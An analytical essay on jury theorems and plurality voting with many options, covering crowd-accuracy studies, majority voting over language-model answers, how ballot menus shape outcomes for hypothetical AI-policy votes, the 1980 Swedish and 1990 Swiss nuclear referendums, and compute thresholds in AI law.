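*Large elections with multiple alternatives* (Goertz and Maniquet, 2013) identified failures of this kind, in which voters follow their own evidence and the correct option still loses. Goertz proved that this cannot happen with two options, provided that voters with different evidence disagree about which option is more likely to be correct. If one option is winning whether or not it is correct, its lead is smaller when it is wrong. A voter who imagines a tie therefore takes the tie as a sign that the other option is correct, and switches to that option. With three options, the most likely tie may not involve the correct option that is losing.

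In another bad equilibrium, which can arise with any number of options, everybody votes for the same option regardless of their evidence. A single vote then matters only if almost nobody else turns up. Low turnout is not evidence about which option is correct, so each voter has only her own evidence and prior beliefs to go on. If everyone in the example began by giving A a 40% chance and B and C 30% each, even voters with evidence for B or C would think A was the most likely option. Everyone would then vote for A, whatever their evidence.

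Few people make calculations like these before a national vote, but the advice not to waste a vote on an option with no chance is a familiar, cruder version. That advice can keep a good option at the bottom simply because everyone expects it to be there. Goertz's theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that voters will find it. It also assumes that all voters want the same result.

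### Turning evidence into votes

Evidence doesn't always point to one of the options on the ballot. Chierichetti and Kleinberg illustrate this with urns. Suppose three urns contain 20%, 50% and 80% blue marbles, and the rest are red. One of the urns is on the table. Each voter privately draws a marble from it, puts it back and votes on which urn it is. The best guess is the 20% urn after drawing a red marble and the 80% urn after drawing a blue one. If everyone votes for their best guess, nobody votes for the 50% urn, even when it is the one on the table.

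Under Chierichetti and Kleinberg's rule, voters who draw a red marble choose the 20% urn about 60% of the time and the middle urn about 40% of the time. Voters who draw a blue marble split the same way between the 80% urn and the middle urn. If the marbles come from the middle urn, it gets 40% of the vote and the others get 30% each. If they come from the 20% urn, it gets 48%, the middle urn 40% and the 80% urn 12%. A rule of this kind exists for any number of options, unless two of them produce evidence in exactly the same proportions.

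In this example, the rule works only if voters choose the middle urn within a narrow range, between 33% and 44% of the time. If they choose it less often, it loses when it is correct, and if they choose it more often, it wins when it is wrong. Voters must also know what each urn contains. The result is therefore better read as a proof of what plurality voting can achieve than as a description of how people vote.

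The theorem also needs many voters. When the options differ by small, even steps, like urns that each hold one more blue marble than the last, the number of voters needed grows with the fifth power of the number of options rather than the cube. Doubling the number of options then takes about 32 times as many voters. If voters could divide a single vote among several options, it would take only about four times as many.

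### Tests with an answer key

Researchers can test whether people meet the competence premise by asking them questions with known answers. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, put 1,000 questions on 50 subjects to 1,707 people in the United States and collected about 510,000 answers. On 600 of the questions, respondents chose from a list, for instance to name a flag, a dog breed or the emotion on a face. The most popular answer was right 72% of the time, while random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Across the 20 questions on a subject, the crowd scored, on average, at the 87th percentile of individual scores.

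On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each version of the experiment. Groups that large would hardly ever miss the correct answer if people were clearly more likely to choose it than any other. So on most of the 28% of questions that the crowd got wrong, a wrong answer was probably the most likely choice or nearly so.

In another version, the crowd's success rate fell to 67% when respondents could see the three most popular answers so far. The first three people to answer a question saw no other answers, and if they happened to do badly, the crowd did not recover. Showing people the three most recent answers, or three from the most confident respondents, made no significant difference. This fits Pivato's condition fairly well, since a running tally influences every later voter in the same direction, while the latest three answers keep changing.

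*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) examines why the most popular answer is sometimes wrong. Most respondents correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, but most also said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Nearly everyone knows Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but only a minority knows the capital is Harrisburg.

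Knowledge that everyone shares can mislead experts too. Art professionals know that few works sell for more than $30,000, so they hesitate to price an unfamiliar one above that. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional correctly put it above the $30,000 line 30% of the time, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all had the same reason to guess low, so combining their votes amplified the error.

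Prelec and colleagues proposed asking people both to vote and to predict how others will vote, and then choosing the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Across 490 two-option questions, this made 21.3% fewer errors than majority rule. The method would also help the voters in the example of the misleading report. If B were correct, a report in its favour would give it 58% of the vote and A 21%. B in fact gets 51% and A gets 28%, so voters who knew these figures would find A surprisingly popular, but real voters don't know them.

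### Repeated answers from language models

Language models match List and Goodin's assumptions more closely. If the same model answers the same question many times from scratch, its answers all have the same probabilities and don't influence each other. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025) collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 models and used them to estimate how often the most frequent answer would be right with infinitely many answers. One of their four problem sets was the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the list of options is complete and exactly one is correct.

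GPT-OSS-20B's limit on this exam was 90.0%. The limit assumes unlimited independent votes, so the model misses the other 10% of problems because it is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one, not because of bad luck. The weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had a limit of 73.0%, but the best mixture of the two reached 93.3%. The mixture did better than either model alone because the two models did not always favour the same wrong answers.

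Votes with few voters fail more often. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from each of three open models on 150 competition problems. The most frequent answer was right 78.4% of the time. In 57% of the cases where it was wrong, none of the 16 answers was correct, so no method of counting them could have found the right one.

Different models often make the same mistakes. On the multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

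Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judge other models' work. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the usual formula, n/(1 + 0.21(n − 1)), even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than five.

### From test questions to policy

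A success rate of 72% or 90% doesn't carry over to votes on policy, because the rate depends on how researchers chose the questions. Simoiu and colleagues, for example, tried to leave out questions that everyone could answer or on which nobody could become an expert. There is no comparable set of policy questions with known answers. Nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a question about AI policy is like the one about Columbia or the one about Philadelphia.

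The voters' motives also differ. Simoiu and colleagues paid a bonus for accuracy, and no one had a stake in which dog breed won. A vote on licensing AI developers would affect people's jobs and companies' profits, so some voters would have a reason to support a policy they did not think was best for everyone. Interested parties would also have a reason to publish misleading reports.

Prelec and colleagues think their method could be used on questions with no answer key, including public policy questions. But they warn that the answer that best fits the available evidence may still be wrong if that evidence is misleading.

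## What "exhaustive, with exactly one correct" means

The mathematics exam in the language-model tests fit the theorem because every possible answer was listed and exactly one was correct. A list of AI policies can fail to meet these conditions in four ways.

| Condition | A ballot on AI that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The options are exclusive | "Licences" or "audits", because a government could adopt both |
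| The menu is exhaustive | "A pause" or "licensing", because many other policies are possible |
| At least one option is correct | Three policies that would each do more harm than good |
| No more than one option is correct | Two licensing schemes that would work equally well |

If the possible answers to a question of fact are exclusive and exhaustive, exactly one is correct. For example, if the answers to "How many people were in the room?" don't overlap and cover every number, one is true and the rest are false. But a list of policies can be exclusive and exhaustive without containing exactly one correct policy. A pause can't last both six months and twelve, but the two lengths might be equally good. And if the standard is that no serious accident ever happens, even a list of every possible policy might contain none that meets it.

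List and Goodin's proof doesn't use exclusiveness or exhaustiveness. It assumes only that voters are more likely to choose one particular option than any other, and that option then almost certainly wins a large vote. Calling the option "correct" is a separate claim, and the four conditions matter because they affect whether exactly one option is correct.

### Two readings of "correct"

Writers on epistemic democracy usually picture a choice between the correct answer and an incorrect one, according to *Does this democracy work* (2025). But Siscoe points out in *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* that a policy can be more or less effective, but not correct or incorrect in the way that a guilty verdict can be. Siscoe instead treats voters as choosing between better and worse policies, so Condorcet's theorem applies if they are more likely than not to choose the best. The theorem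 can also be applied to any other property that one option has and the other lacks. For example, if each voter has a 51% chance of identifying which of two politicians would do more for the poor, the majority becomes more likely to pick the right one as voters are added.

"Correct" can mean two things. An option is *right outright* if it meets a standard that doesn't depend on what else is listed, such as "the defendant did it" or "no possible policy would be better". An option is *the best of those listed* if every other option on the list is worse. Adding a better option to the list changes which policy is the best of those listed, but not whether a policy is right outright.

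List and Goodin don't choose between these readings. They refer to a fact about "the best or right" outcome, and they take the options as given. Horn's *Before and After Epistemic Democracy* is closer to the second reading. It compares an option's probability of truth with that of the alternatives "made available to the choosers".

### The best of a bad list

If "correct" means the best of the options listed, the ballot is always exhaustive, because every finite list has a best option or several that tie for best. The theorem can therefore still apply to a ballot with only three of the hundreds of possible AI policies.

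The conclusion is then much weaker. Suppose an impartial judge would score the best possible AI policy at 90 out of 100, but the ballot offers three policies that would score 30, 20 and 10. If each voter is more likely to choose the policy that scores 30 than either of the others, a national vote will almost certainly elect it. The result is good evidence that this policy is better than the other two, but no evidence that it is a good policy. Riker's worry about rigging applies in full, because an official who wants a poor policy to win can list it with worse ones.

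Voters who can recognise the best of all the policies may be bad at recognising the best of those left after it is removed. Suppose X is the best of three policies, Y the second best and Z the worst, and voters choose them with probabilities 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. X wins a large vote. If an official removes X and its supporters divide evenly, Y beats Z by 0.52 to 0.48. But Z may resemble X more than Y does. If three quarters of X's supporters move to Z, Z wins by 0.58 to 0.42. The theorem's premise then fails for the remaining two policies even though it held for all three and no voter has changed her mind about any policy.

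If "correct" means right in absolute terms, and not just the best of the options offered, the ballot may not include a correct option. A large electorate will still produce a clear winner, and nobody could tell from the vote count that the correct option was missing. A government that has to adopt one of three policies can reasonably ask which of them is best. But to claim that the public has found the right policy, it needs a separate argument about how those three got onto the ballot.

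### When two options are equally good

Suppose that two licensing schemes are equally good and a third policy is worse, and that each voter chooses each scheme with probability 0.30 and the worse policy with probability 0.40. Each voter then has a 60% chance of choosing one of the best policies, which is above the 50% that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. The worse policy still wins, because the votes for the best policies are split between the two schemes.

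List and Goodin's figures for voting probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 also apply here, except that the option with 0.40 is now a wrong one. It wins outright 66.6% of the time with 51 voters and about 95% of the time with 265.

Having two equally good options does no harm if voters are more likely to choose each of them than any other option. If the two best options have probabilities of 0.35 each and a third has 0.30, one of the best two almost certainly wins a large vote. Each wins half of the time, by Braha and de Aguiar's rule for tied options. More generally, the most popular of the best options has to lead the strongest rival. If r options are equally good and a voter has a total probability c of choosing one of them, an even split gives each a probability of c/r, which has to exceed the strongest rival's. With four equally good policies and an even split, voters who are right 79%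 of the time give each one less than 20%, and a single bad policy with the other 21% beats them all.

This failure comes more from the voting rule than from the voters. If everyone in the 60% ranks both good schemes above the worse policy, either scheme would beat it by 60 to 40 in a two-way vote, but plurality rule counts only first choices.

Exact ties are probably rare among real policies, but near-ties split the vote in the same way. They also make the idea of a single correct option look rather strict. If one licensing scheme is very slightly better than the other, electing the worse one counts as a complete failure unless the standard allows degrees of correctness.

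### The disjunction problem

A more general difficulty is that the number of options depends on who lists them. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) calls this the disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement of the form "B or C").

His example has three options, of which A is correct. Voters who are just better than random might choose A with probability 0.34 and B and C with probability 0.33 each. If they must instead choose between A and "B or C", leaving the choice between B and C for later, there are only two options, and being just better than random means choosing A with probability above 0.5. The same seemingly modest assumption now implies that the same people, with the same evidence, are much better at identifying A.

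Estlund's second example is the proverb about blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. If someone asks them whether the animal is an elephant, a coin toss would be right half of the time. But the answer "no" covers every other animal, including hippos, rhinos, mules and horses. A man who has felt only a leg may sensibly think some other animal is more likely than an elephant, and answer no. If 51 such men each had a 20% chance of answering yes, and erred independently, a majority would give the right answer less than once in a million votes.

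Political options are often disjunctions too. A "yes" vote on building a bridge over a channel covers a bridge with two lanes or four, built now or later. Estlund observes that almost any law or policy leaves such differences open, in its aims as well as its means. If the ballot had listed the versions separately, voters would have needed less competence to count as "better than random".

List and Goodin's premise compares the correct option with each rival rather than with chance, but regrouping the options can also make it false. In Estlund's first example, A wins a large vote when the three options are separate. If B and C are combined and voters keep the same opinions, A gets 34% and loses to "B or C", which gets 66%.

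### One electorate, four menus

The same thing can happen with AI policy. Suppose a pause is the correct policy and voters choose it with probability 0.28, licensing with 0.25, reporting duties with 0.25 and no new law with 0.22. Each option means that policy alone, since a government could otherwise combine some of them. The table shows what happens if officials change the list of options while voters keep their opinions, and supporters of a policy split evenly between its versions.

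| Menu | Voter's probabilities | Winner of a large vote |
|---|---|---|
| Original four options | Pause 0.28, licensing 0.25, reporting 0.25, no new law 0.22 | Pause |
| Pause split in two | Two pauses 0.14 each, licensing 0.25, reporting 0.25, no new law 0.22 | Licensing or reporting, equally often |
| Licensing and reporting merged | Pause 0.28, licensing or reporting 0.50, no new law 0.22 | Licensing or reporting, as one option |
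| Pause, licensing and reporting each split in two | Two pauses 0.14 each, four other versions 0.125 each, no new law 0.22 | No new law |

On the original menu, the pause leads its strongest rivals by three percentage points. By the same approximation as before, it has about a 95% chance of winning with 2,300 voters.

The two versions of the pause might be a fixed six-month halt and a halt that lasts until developers pass a safety test. Listing both moves the pause from first place to joint last. An uneven split would rarely keep it first, because one version would need a probability above 0.25, which means nearly nine in ten of the pause's supporters would have to choose that version. Chierichetti and Kleinberg showed that a longer menu may also need a much larger electorate.

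Merging options has an even stronger effect. An option such as "new duties for developers, with the details to follow" could cover both licensing and reporting, and would attract half of the voters. In a vote of only 50 people, it would beat the pause, which is the correct policy, with a probability of about 95%. On the menu where the pause wins, it takes thousands of voters to find it.

"No new law" was the least popular of the original four options, but it wins with 22% when the menu splits the other three. So every policy in the original menu can win some version of the vote without any voter changing her mind.

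Real voters would not carry their opinions over so mechanically. Some supporters of the pause might drop the weaker version to avoid splitting their vote. Some supporters of licensing might reject a merged option that could turn out to mean only reporting duties. Such reactions could weaken or strengthen the effect of changing the list of options. But a voter who abandons her favourite version because it can't win is voting tactically, which List and Goodin assume nobody does.

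If voters choose an option with probability above one half, merging its rivals cannot defeat it, since together they have less than half. If the probability is below one half, merging all its rivals into one option is enough to defeat it. The theorem's main attraction is that the correct option can win with as little as 28% of the vote, but this is possible only because its rivals divide the rest, and whoever writes the menu decides how they divide it.

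### How far the objection reaches

These examples are all consistent with the theorem, which holds for any fixed menu, provided that the correct option is the one voters are most likely to choose. The pause meets this premise on the original menu but not on the others. The disjunction problem undermines the argument that nobody needs to check the premise because people must surely be at least a little better than chance.

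Estlund attacks that defence and concludes that no assumption about competence comes "for free". He also finds List and Goodin's result underwhelming, because it shows only that the correct option is more likely to win than any other single option, and the wrong options together may still be more likely to win. But he calls the extension to three or more options "certainly progress", and he accepts that very large electorates might do well even if each voter barely beats chance.

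Estlund also does not object to defining random competence as the success rate of a device that picks among the options as they appear on the ballot, but he argues that someone has to show that people do better than the device. He himself relies on discussion as the mechanism. The blind men could probably work out that the animal was an elephant if they told each other what they had felt, whereas voting and then moving towards the majority view would only make them more certain that it was not an elephant.

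Bias is another reason to ask for evidence. When Democrats and Republicans in Congress take opposite sides in a vote between two options, one party is wrong. If this happens often enough, Estlund argues, the parties can't both be better than chance. Either party could easily be worse than chance, and the average member of Congress could be too, for similar reasons.

Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann replied in a survey that Estlund had overstated the problem. They imagine a choice between a road bridge and a footbridge. The ballot could instead have asked voters to choose between one particular road bridge, with two lanes, plants and no street lights, and any other road bridge or footbridge. This would change voters' chances of being right, but Dietrich and Spiekermann see that as a normal feature of voting and not a problem in itself. They think trouble arises only when one option is much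 more specific than the other.

This reply is more convincing for two options than for several. In the AI example, the merged option covers two policies and the pause covers one. This small inequality was enough to change the winner because plurality rule had let the pause win by a small lead. Evidence that voters are competent on one menu is therefore weak evidence that they are competent on another, unless the correct option's lead is large enough to survive a reasonable regrouping.

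### Incredible truths

Dietrich and Spiekermann do concede the case in which one option is very specific, and this case is a problem even if nobody manipulates the set of options. In their example, even if someone's breakfast bowl really did hold 139 corn flakes, that exact number would seem an unlikely answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of incredible truths and gives the example of a panel of climate experts. The experts may easily recognise that the global temperature will rise, but not that it will rise by 2.3°C, because their evidence may fit a slightly different figure just as well.

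Suppose, for example, that experts vote on whether the rise will be 2.3°C, and there is a 5% chance that it will. Each expert votes yes with probability 0.10 if that figure is correct and 0.02 if it is not. An expert is then right 10% of the time in the first case, 98% in the second and about 94% overall. A large panel would almost always vote no, so it would be right about 95% of the time but almost always wrong when the rise was 2.3°C.

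The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the experts' overall competence remains high, so Condorcet's original competence premise still holds. But his independence premise fails, because nearly all the experts are wrong together whenever the answer is 2.3°C. List and Goodin's theorem doesn't help either, because it requires voters to favour the correct option whichever option that is, and a good average over all the possible answers is not enough.

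Options of similar width would avoid this problem. If the menu listed every tenth of a degree separately, the correct figure might get 12% of the votes and its neighbours 11% each, and it would win if enough people voted. A specific option risks losing mainly when it competes with a very broad one.

A ballot on AI could easily create that contest. One option might be "a pause on training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, until an independent body approves the developer's safety tests", and another might be "some other policy". Even people who want a pause may doubt that this exact version is the best one. Yet "some other policy" is the obvious option to add to make the menu exhaustive.

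If officials added a catch-all option to the original four AI options, and it drew equally from the supporters of each, it would win a large vote once more than about 22% of voters chose it. It would then beat the pause even if the pause was correct. If the right policy was not among the original four, the catch-all would be the correct answer, but the government still wouldn't know which policy to adopt. Leaving the catch-all out avoids both outcomes, but the vote can then show, at most, which of the four policies is best.

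## Sweden's three-option vote on nuclear power, 1980

In March 1980, Swedish voters chose among three policies on nuclear power, a risky technology, and two of the policies were nearly the same. The winning policy got 39.1% of the vote and the runner-up 38.7%. The referendum is a real example of the split votes and disputes over which options to offer that appear in the invented AI ballots, and it has more than 40 years of consequences to study.

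### How three options reached the ballot

Swedish parties agreed on nuclear power until 1973, when the Centre Party turned against it. The issue helped remove the Social Democrats from government in 1976 and in 1978 broke up the coalition that had replaced them. Olof Palme, the Social Democratic leader, accepted a referendum only after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Johansson and Westerståhl (*Kärnkraftsavvecklingen*, 1998) argue that he mainly wanted to keep the issue out of that September's election. They are severe critics of Swedish nuclear policy, but the timing supports their claim, since parliament scheduled the vote for six months after the election.

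Party leaders wrote the three options, which they called lines. Sweden then had six reactors running, four ready to start and two under construction.

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Conservatives | Social Democrats, Liberals | Centre Party, Communists |
| Existing reactors | Use at most twelve, and phase them out as fast as jobs and welfare allow | Same text as Line 1 | Close the six running reactors within ten years and never start the rest |
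| Further expansion | None | None | None |
| Ownership | Not mentioned | National and local government to own nuclear plants | Not mentioned |
| Other measures | None | Energy saving, safety committees, a tax on excess hydropower profits | Energy saving, renewables, a ban on uranium mining |

The voting slips for Lines 1 and 2 had the same text on the front, and Line 2's additions were on the back. According to Johansson and Westerståhl, the Social Democrats insisted on two lines only because they did not want to campaign alongside the Conservatives, and Line 2's call for public ownership gave them a reason to separate.

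### The count

Sweden's national statistics office, Statistiska centralbyrån, published the final figures in *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980). Turnout was 75.6%.

| Choice | Votes | Share of valid votes |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 904,968 | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | 1,869,344 | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | 1,846,911 | 38.7% |
| Blank | 157,103 | 3.3% |

Line 2 led Line 3 by 22,433 votes, less than half a percentage point. Suppose that voters had been independent and that the other assumptions of the earlier Bayesian calculation had held. If each voter had been only 1.001 times as likely to choose the correct line as to choose either wrong one, even this lead would have made Line 2 about five billion times as likely to be correct as Line 3.

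That number is not credible, because the same assumptions predict almost equal votes for the two wrong lines, and Lines 1 and 3 finished more than 900,000 votes apart. Voters also took cues from their parties, so their votes were not all separate pieces of evidence. Zetterberg (1980), in *The Swedish Public and Nuclear Energy*, reports polls in which the share of Social Democrats supporting Line 2 rose from 50% in January to 67% in March.

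The lead was also fragile because Line 2's supporters could have switched to Line 1 without changing their minds about reactors. If 22,434 of them, or 1.2%, had done so, Line 3 would have come first.

### Testing the menu

Lines 1 and 2 were compatible as written, because a government that carried out everything in Line 2 would also have carried out everything in Line 1. They conflict only if a vote for Line 1 counts as a vote against public ownership, which Line 1's text doesn't mention.

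Even Lines 1 and 3 conflicted less in their wording than they did in the campaign. Line 1 allowed "not more than" twelve reactors and tied the pace of closure to the need for electricity. A government that thought jobs and welfare could survive a ten-year closure could have followed both texts. But people understood Line 1 as a plan to use all twelve reactors, so the choice in practice was between using them and closing them early.

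The ballot also left out policies that some people wanted. Zetterberg observes that all the lines ruled out further expansion, so the politicians who wrote the options had already decided that question against the nuclear industry. Johansson and Westerståhl reproduce a survey that asked people to choose among five policies and compared their answers with the line they supported. The last column of the table below combines the answers in proportion to each line's votes.

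| Preferred policy | Line 1 voters | Line 2 voters | Line 3 voters | All three (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close running reactors at once | 0% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| Close them within ten years | 3% | 9% | 64% | 30% |
| Use twelve, then do not replace them | 18% | 51% | 8% | 27% |
| Use twelve, and decide later about replacing them | 69% | 35% | 2% | 28% |
| Build more than twelve | 8% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
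| Don't know or no answer | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Most Line 1 voters wanted to leave open whether Sweden would phase out nuclear power, although Line 1's text promised a phase-out. Nearly a quarter of Line 3 voters wanted the reactors shut at once, but Line 3 allowed ten years unless safety studies showed that immediate closure was necessary. Anyone who rejected all three lines could only cast a blank vote or stay at home.

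The survey also suggests that a longer list of options could have produced a different winner. If everyone had voted for their preferred policy among the five, closure within ten years would have come first with about 30%, though its lead over the next policy is too small for a survey to establish. Well over half of these voters wanted to use all twelve reactors, but they disagreed, mainly about what should happen decades later when the reactors wore out.

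Whether any line was correct depends on the standard used to judge it, and voters did not share one. When Zetterberg's polling institute asked in 1980 what mattered most in an energy source, about a third of people said safety for the environment, another third said freedom from risk, about a quarter said availability in a crisis or war, and roughly a tenth said low cost. For each standard, one line might have been best, but the ballot did not specify which standard to use or how to weigh them.

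### Two options or three?

Many people read the result as a vote between two options, in which Swedes decided by a clear majority to use their reactors. Lines 1 and 2 together got 58.1%. Johansson and Westerståhl put this combined share at nearly two thirds, which is too high even if blank votes are excluded.

Good evidence supports this reading. In surveys before the vote, 86% of voters described themselves as mainly for or against nuclear power, and a majority disliked splitting the pro-nuclear side into two lines. The government gave Line 3 as much campaign money as the other two lines combined, as if there were only two sides.

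But the parties had not agreed on how to interpret the result. Thorbjörn Fälldin, the Centre Party leader and prime minister, thought that votes for Lines 1 and 2 should count together. Palme held that if no line got a majority, the government should carry out Line 2 as the compromise, even if it got only 2% and the others 49% each. Zetterberg expected that if Line 3 had come first, some of its supporters would have objected to adding the other two together. This is an example of the disjunction problem, in which people could still dispute how to group the options after the vote.

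The pairwise rule supports Palme's claim, even though the claim sounds self-serving. If all the supporters of Lines 1 and 3 ranked Line 2 second, Line 2 would beat either rival by 51% to 49% in a two-way vote, even though almost nobody ranked it first.

A ranked ballot would have shown whether voters saw Line 2 as a compromise. Researchers questioned voters by telephone and in person before the vote, and by post after it, for the University of Gothenburg's *Referendum study 1980*. The answers that Johansson and Westerståhl reproduce are about reactor policy and do not rank the lines, but some second choices are fairly easy to guess from them.

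Line 3 could have beaten Line 2 in a two-way vote only if more than 51% of Line 1 voters preferred it, assuming they all voted. This is very unlikely, since just 3% of them wanted closure within ten years. Line 1 could have beaten Line 2 only with the support of more than 76% of Line 3 voters. That is also unlikely, because Line 3 attracted many left-wing voters, who had a reason to prefer public ownership. Line 2 would therefore probably have won under the pairwise rule and the Hare system too, although the split in the pro-nuclear vote almost made it lose under plurality.

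### What Sweden did with the result

The ballot gave no closing date for Line 2, so politicians had to set one. In a 1980 bill, the government interpreted the result as permission to use twelve reactors for their technical lifetime, which it estimated at about 25 years. The last reactor was due to start in 1985, and a parliamentary committee concluded that Sweden should close all twelve by 2010.

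Johansson and Westerståhl point out that the committee later undermined this figure. In 1988 it found that 25 years was the period for writing off the reactors' cost, and that their builders had designed them to last at least 40. But a campaign leaflet for Line 2, *Därför linje 2* (1980), had proposed using nuclear power for 20 to 25 years. The leaflet is weak grounds for a national deadline, especially if the voters who gave Line 2 its victory had never read it.

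The deadline did not last:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Parliament adopts 2010 as the closing date |
| 1988 | After the Chernobyl disaster, the government schedules two early closures, for 1995 and 1996 |
| 1991 | Three parties agree to abandon the early closures |
| 1997 | Parliament drops the 2010 deadline but approves closing two reactors at Barsebäck |
| 1999 and 2005 | The two Barsebäck reactors close |
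| 2010 | Parliament allows new reactors to replace old ones |
| 2016–2020 | Owners permanently close four more reactors, mainly for commercial reasons |
| 2023 | Parliament removes the limit of ten reactors |
| 2025 | A law offering state support for new reactors takes effect |
| 2026 | A ban on uranium mining, introduced in 2018, ends |

Six of the twelve reactors still run, and the Swedish government now wants to build more, which none of the three lines allowed. The government also did not carry out in full the plan for public ownership in Line 2, the winning line, and some nuclear plants remained partly private. In practice, Line 2 lost much of what distinguished it from Line 1.

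### Did later events reveal the correct line?

Sweden has used its reactors for decades without a major release of radiation, but this is weaker evidence for Lines 1 and 2 than it seems. The reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 450 years since the vote. The chance of having no major accident in that time was 64% if the yearly risk per reactor was one in 1,000, and above 99% if it was one in 100,000. The clean record therefore favours the lower estimate by a factor of only about 1.6. It also doesn't show how well Sweden would have coped without the reactors, because no government tried Line 3.

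Supporters of Line 3 have a similar problem, because the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 showed that disasters can happen, but not that Swedish reactors were dangerous enough to justify early closure. The later return to nuclear power does not prove that Line 3 was wrong in 1980 either, since the right policy depends on fuel prices, technology and climate knowledge, which can change from one decade to the next.

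Public opinion does not settle which policy was correct, because it kept changing. In the summer after Chernobyl, 57% of Swedes in one survey wanted to close the reactors before 2010. That autumn, Johansson and Westerståhl found that only 34% wanted to close them faster than planned, although different wording may explain some of the drop. Support for using nuclear power in the long term rose from 26% in 2017 to 40% in 2021.

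Experts also disagreed with the public. In 1998, Johansson and Westerståhl asked the public and professors of science and technology to choose among three policies: closing reactors by government decision, using them until they had to close for safety or cost reasons, and developing the technology so that Sweden could build more. About 60% of the public chose the second policy, and 61% of the professors chose the third. If exactly one policy was correct, members of at least one group were more likely to choose a wrong policy than the correct one. We cannot tell from the survey which group this was. The professors knew more about reactors, but that does not make them better judges of how much risk other people should accept.

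With better evidence, researchers could perhaps determine which line would have produced the cheapest electricity or the fewest deaths. They would also need a standard for weighing those results to judge which line was correct overall, and Sweden had not agreed on one before the vote.

### Switzerland asks two questions

Switzerland put a similar choice to voters on 23 September 1990, but as two separate yes-or-no questions. A ten-year halt on new nuclear plants passed with 54.5% of the vote, and a phase-out of nuclear power failed with 47.1%.

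Suppose the same people answered both questions, and everyone who wanted a phase-out also supported the halt. Then 47.1% voted for both, 7.4% for the halt alone and 45.5% for neither. Switzerland adopted the halt alone, the combination with the fewest supporters. If these three options had been on a single ballot under plurality rule, the halt alone would have come last and the phase-out would have won.

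Still, the adopted policy was arguably a compromise. On the same assumptions, it would have beaten the phase-out by 52.9% to 47.1% and no action by 54.5% to 45.5%. It was close to Palme's imaginary Line 2 in that it won with very few first choices.

The same opinions can therefore support different policies, depending on which jury theorem is applied. If voters were more likely than not to be right on each question, Condorcet's theorem supports the halt alone. If they were more likely to choose the correct combination than any other, List and Goodin's theorem supports the phase-out. These premises cannot both be true here. Separate questions work better when the middle option is correct and voters err in both directions, because the errors can cancel out on each question, whereas on a single ballot the same errors can put the correct option last.

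Separate questions also avoid some of Sweden's difficulties. Yes and no are mutually exclusive and cover every answer to the question. Two similar policies cannot split each other's votes, and a question on public ownership would have let Line 3 voters express a view on it. The Swiss halt also had a fixed length and ended in 2000. In 2003, voters rejected both an extension and another proposal for a phase-out.

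But separate questions can produce results that make little sense together. Swiss voters could have accepted the phase-out and rejected the halt, allowing companies to start plants that the country had decided to abandon. The format also doesn't let voters say they support a halt only if there is no phase-out, or only as a step towards one. Someone still has to choose the questions, too. Campaigners had written both Swiss proposals, and a voter who wanted a five-year halt had to decide whether ten years was better than none.

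## Compute thresholds: choosing a number on a scale

A compute threshold can be any number of training operations, but a ballot can list only a few of them. The Swiss halt on nuclear plants raised the same problem, since it could have lasted any number of years. But thresholds run from low to high, and that order allows a better way of combining votes than plurality rule.

### Why regulators count operations

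An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Parameters are the model's adjustable internal numbers, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with one billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²³ operations, and training one with 100 billion parameters on the same data takes about 10²⁵.

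Regulators care about harm, which nobody can measure before a model exists, but a developer knows roughly how much compute it is about to use. California's law (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) directs a state department, when it reviews the law's definitions, to aim for ones that developers can apply early, preferably before training, and that are simple and open to outside checks. Training compute does well on at least early use and simplicity. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* likewise thought that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether a compute criterion covers their models.

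### The figures in December 2026

| Rule | Operations | Effect of exceeding the figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force |
| European Commission guidelines | 10²³ | A model that generates language, or images or video from text, probably counts as general-purpose | In use, but not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The model is a "frontier model" | In force |
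| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The model is a "frontier model" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU figures allow exceptions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, crossing 10²⁵ creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the line. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. The lower figure, from the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), also allows exceptions in both directions.

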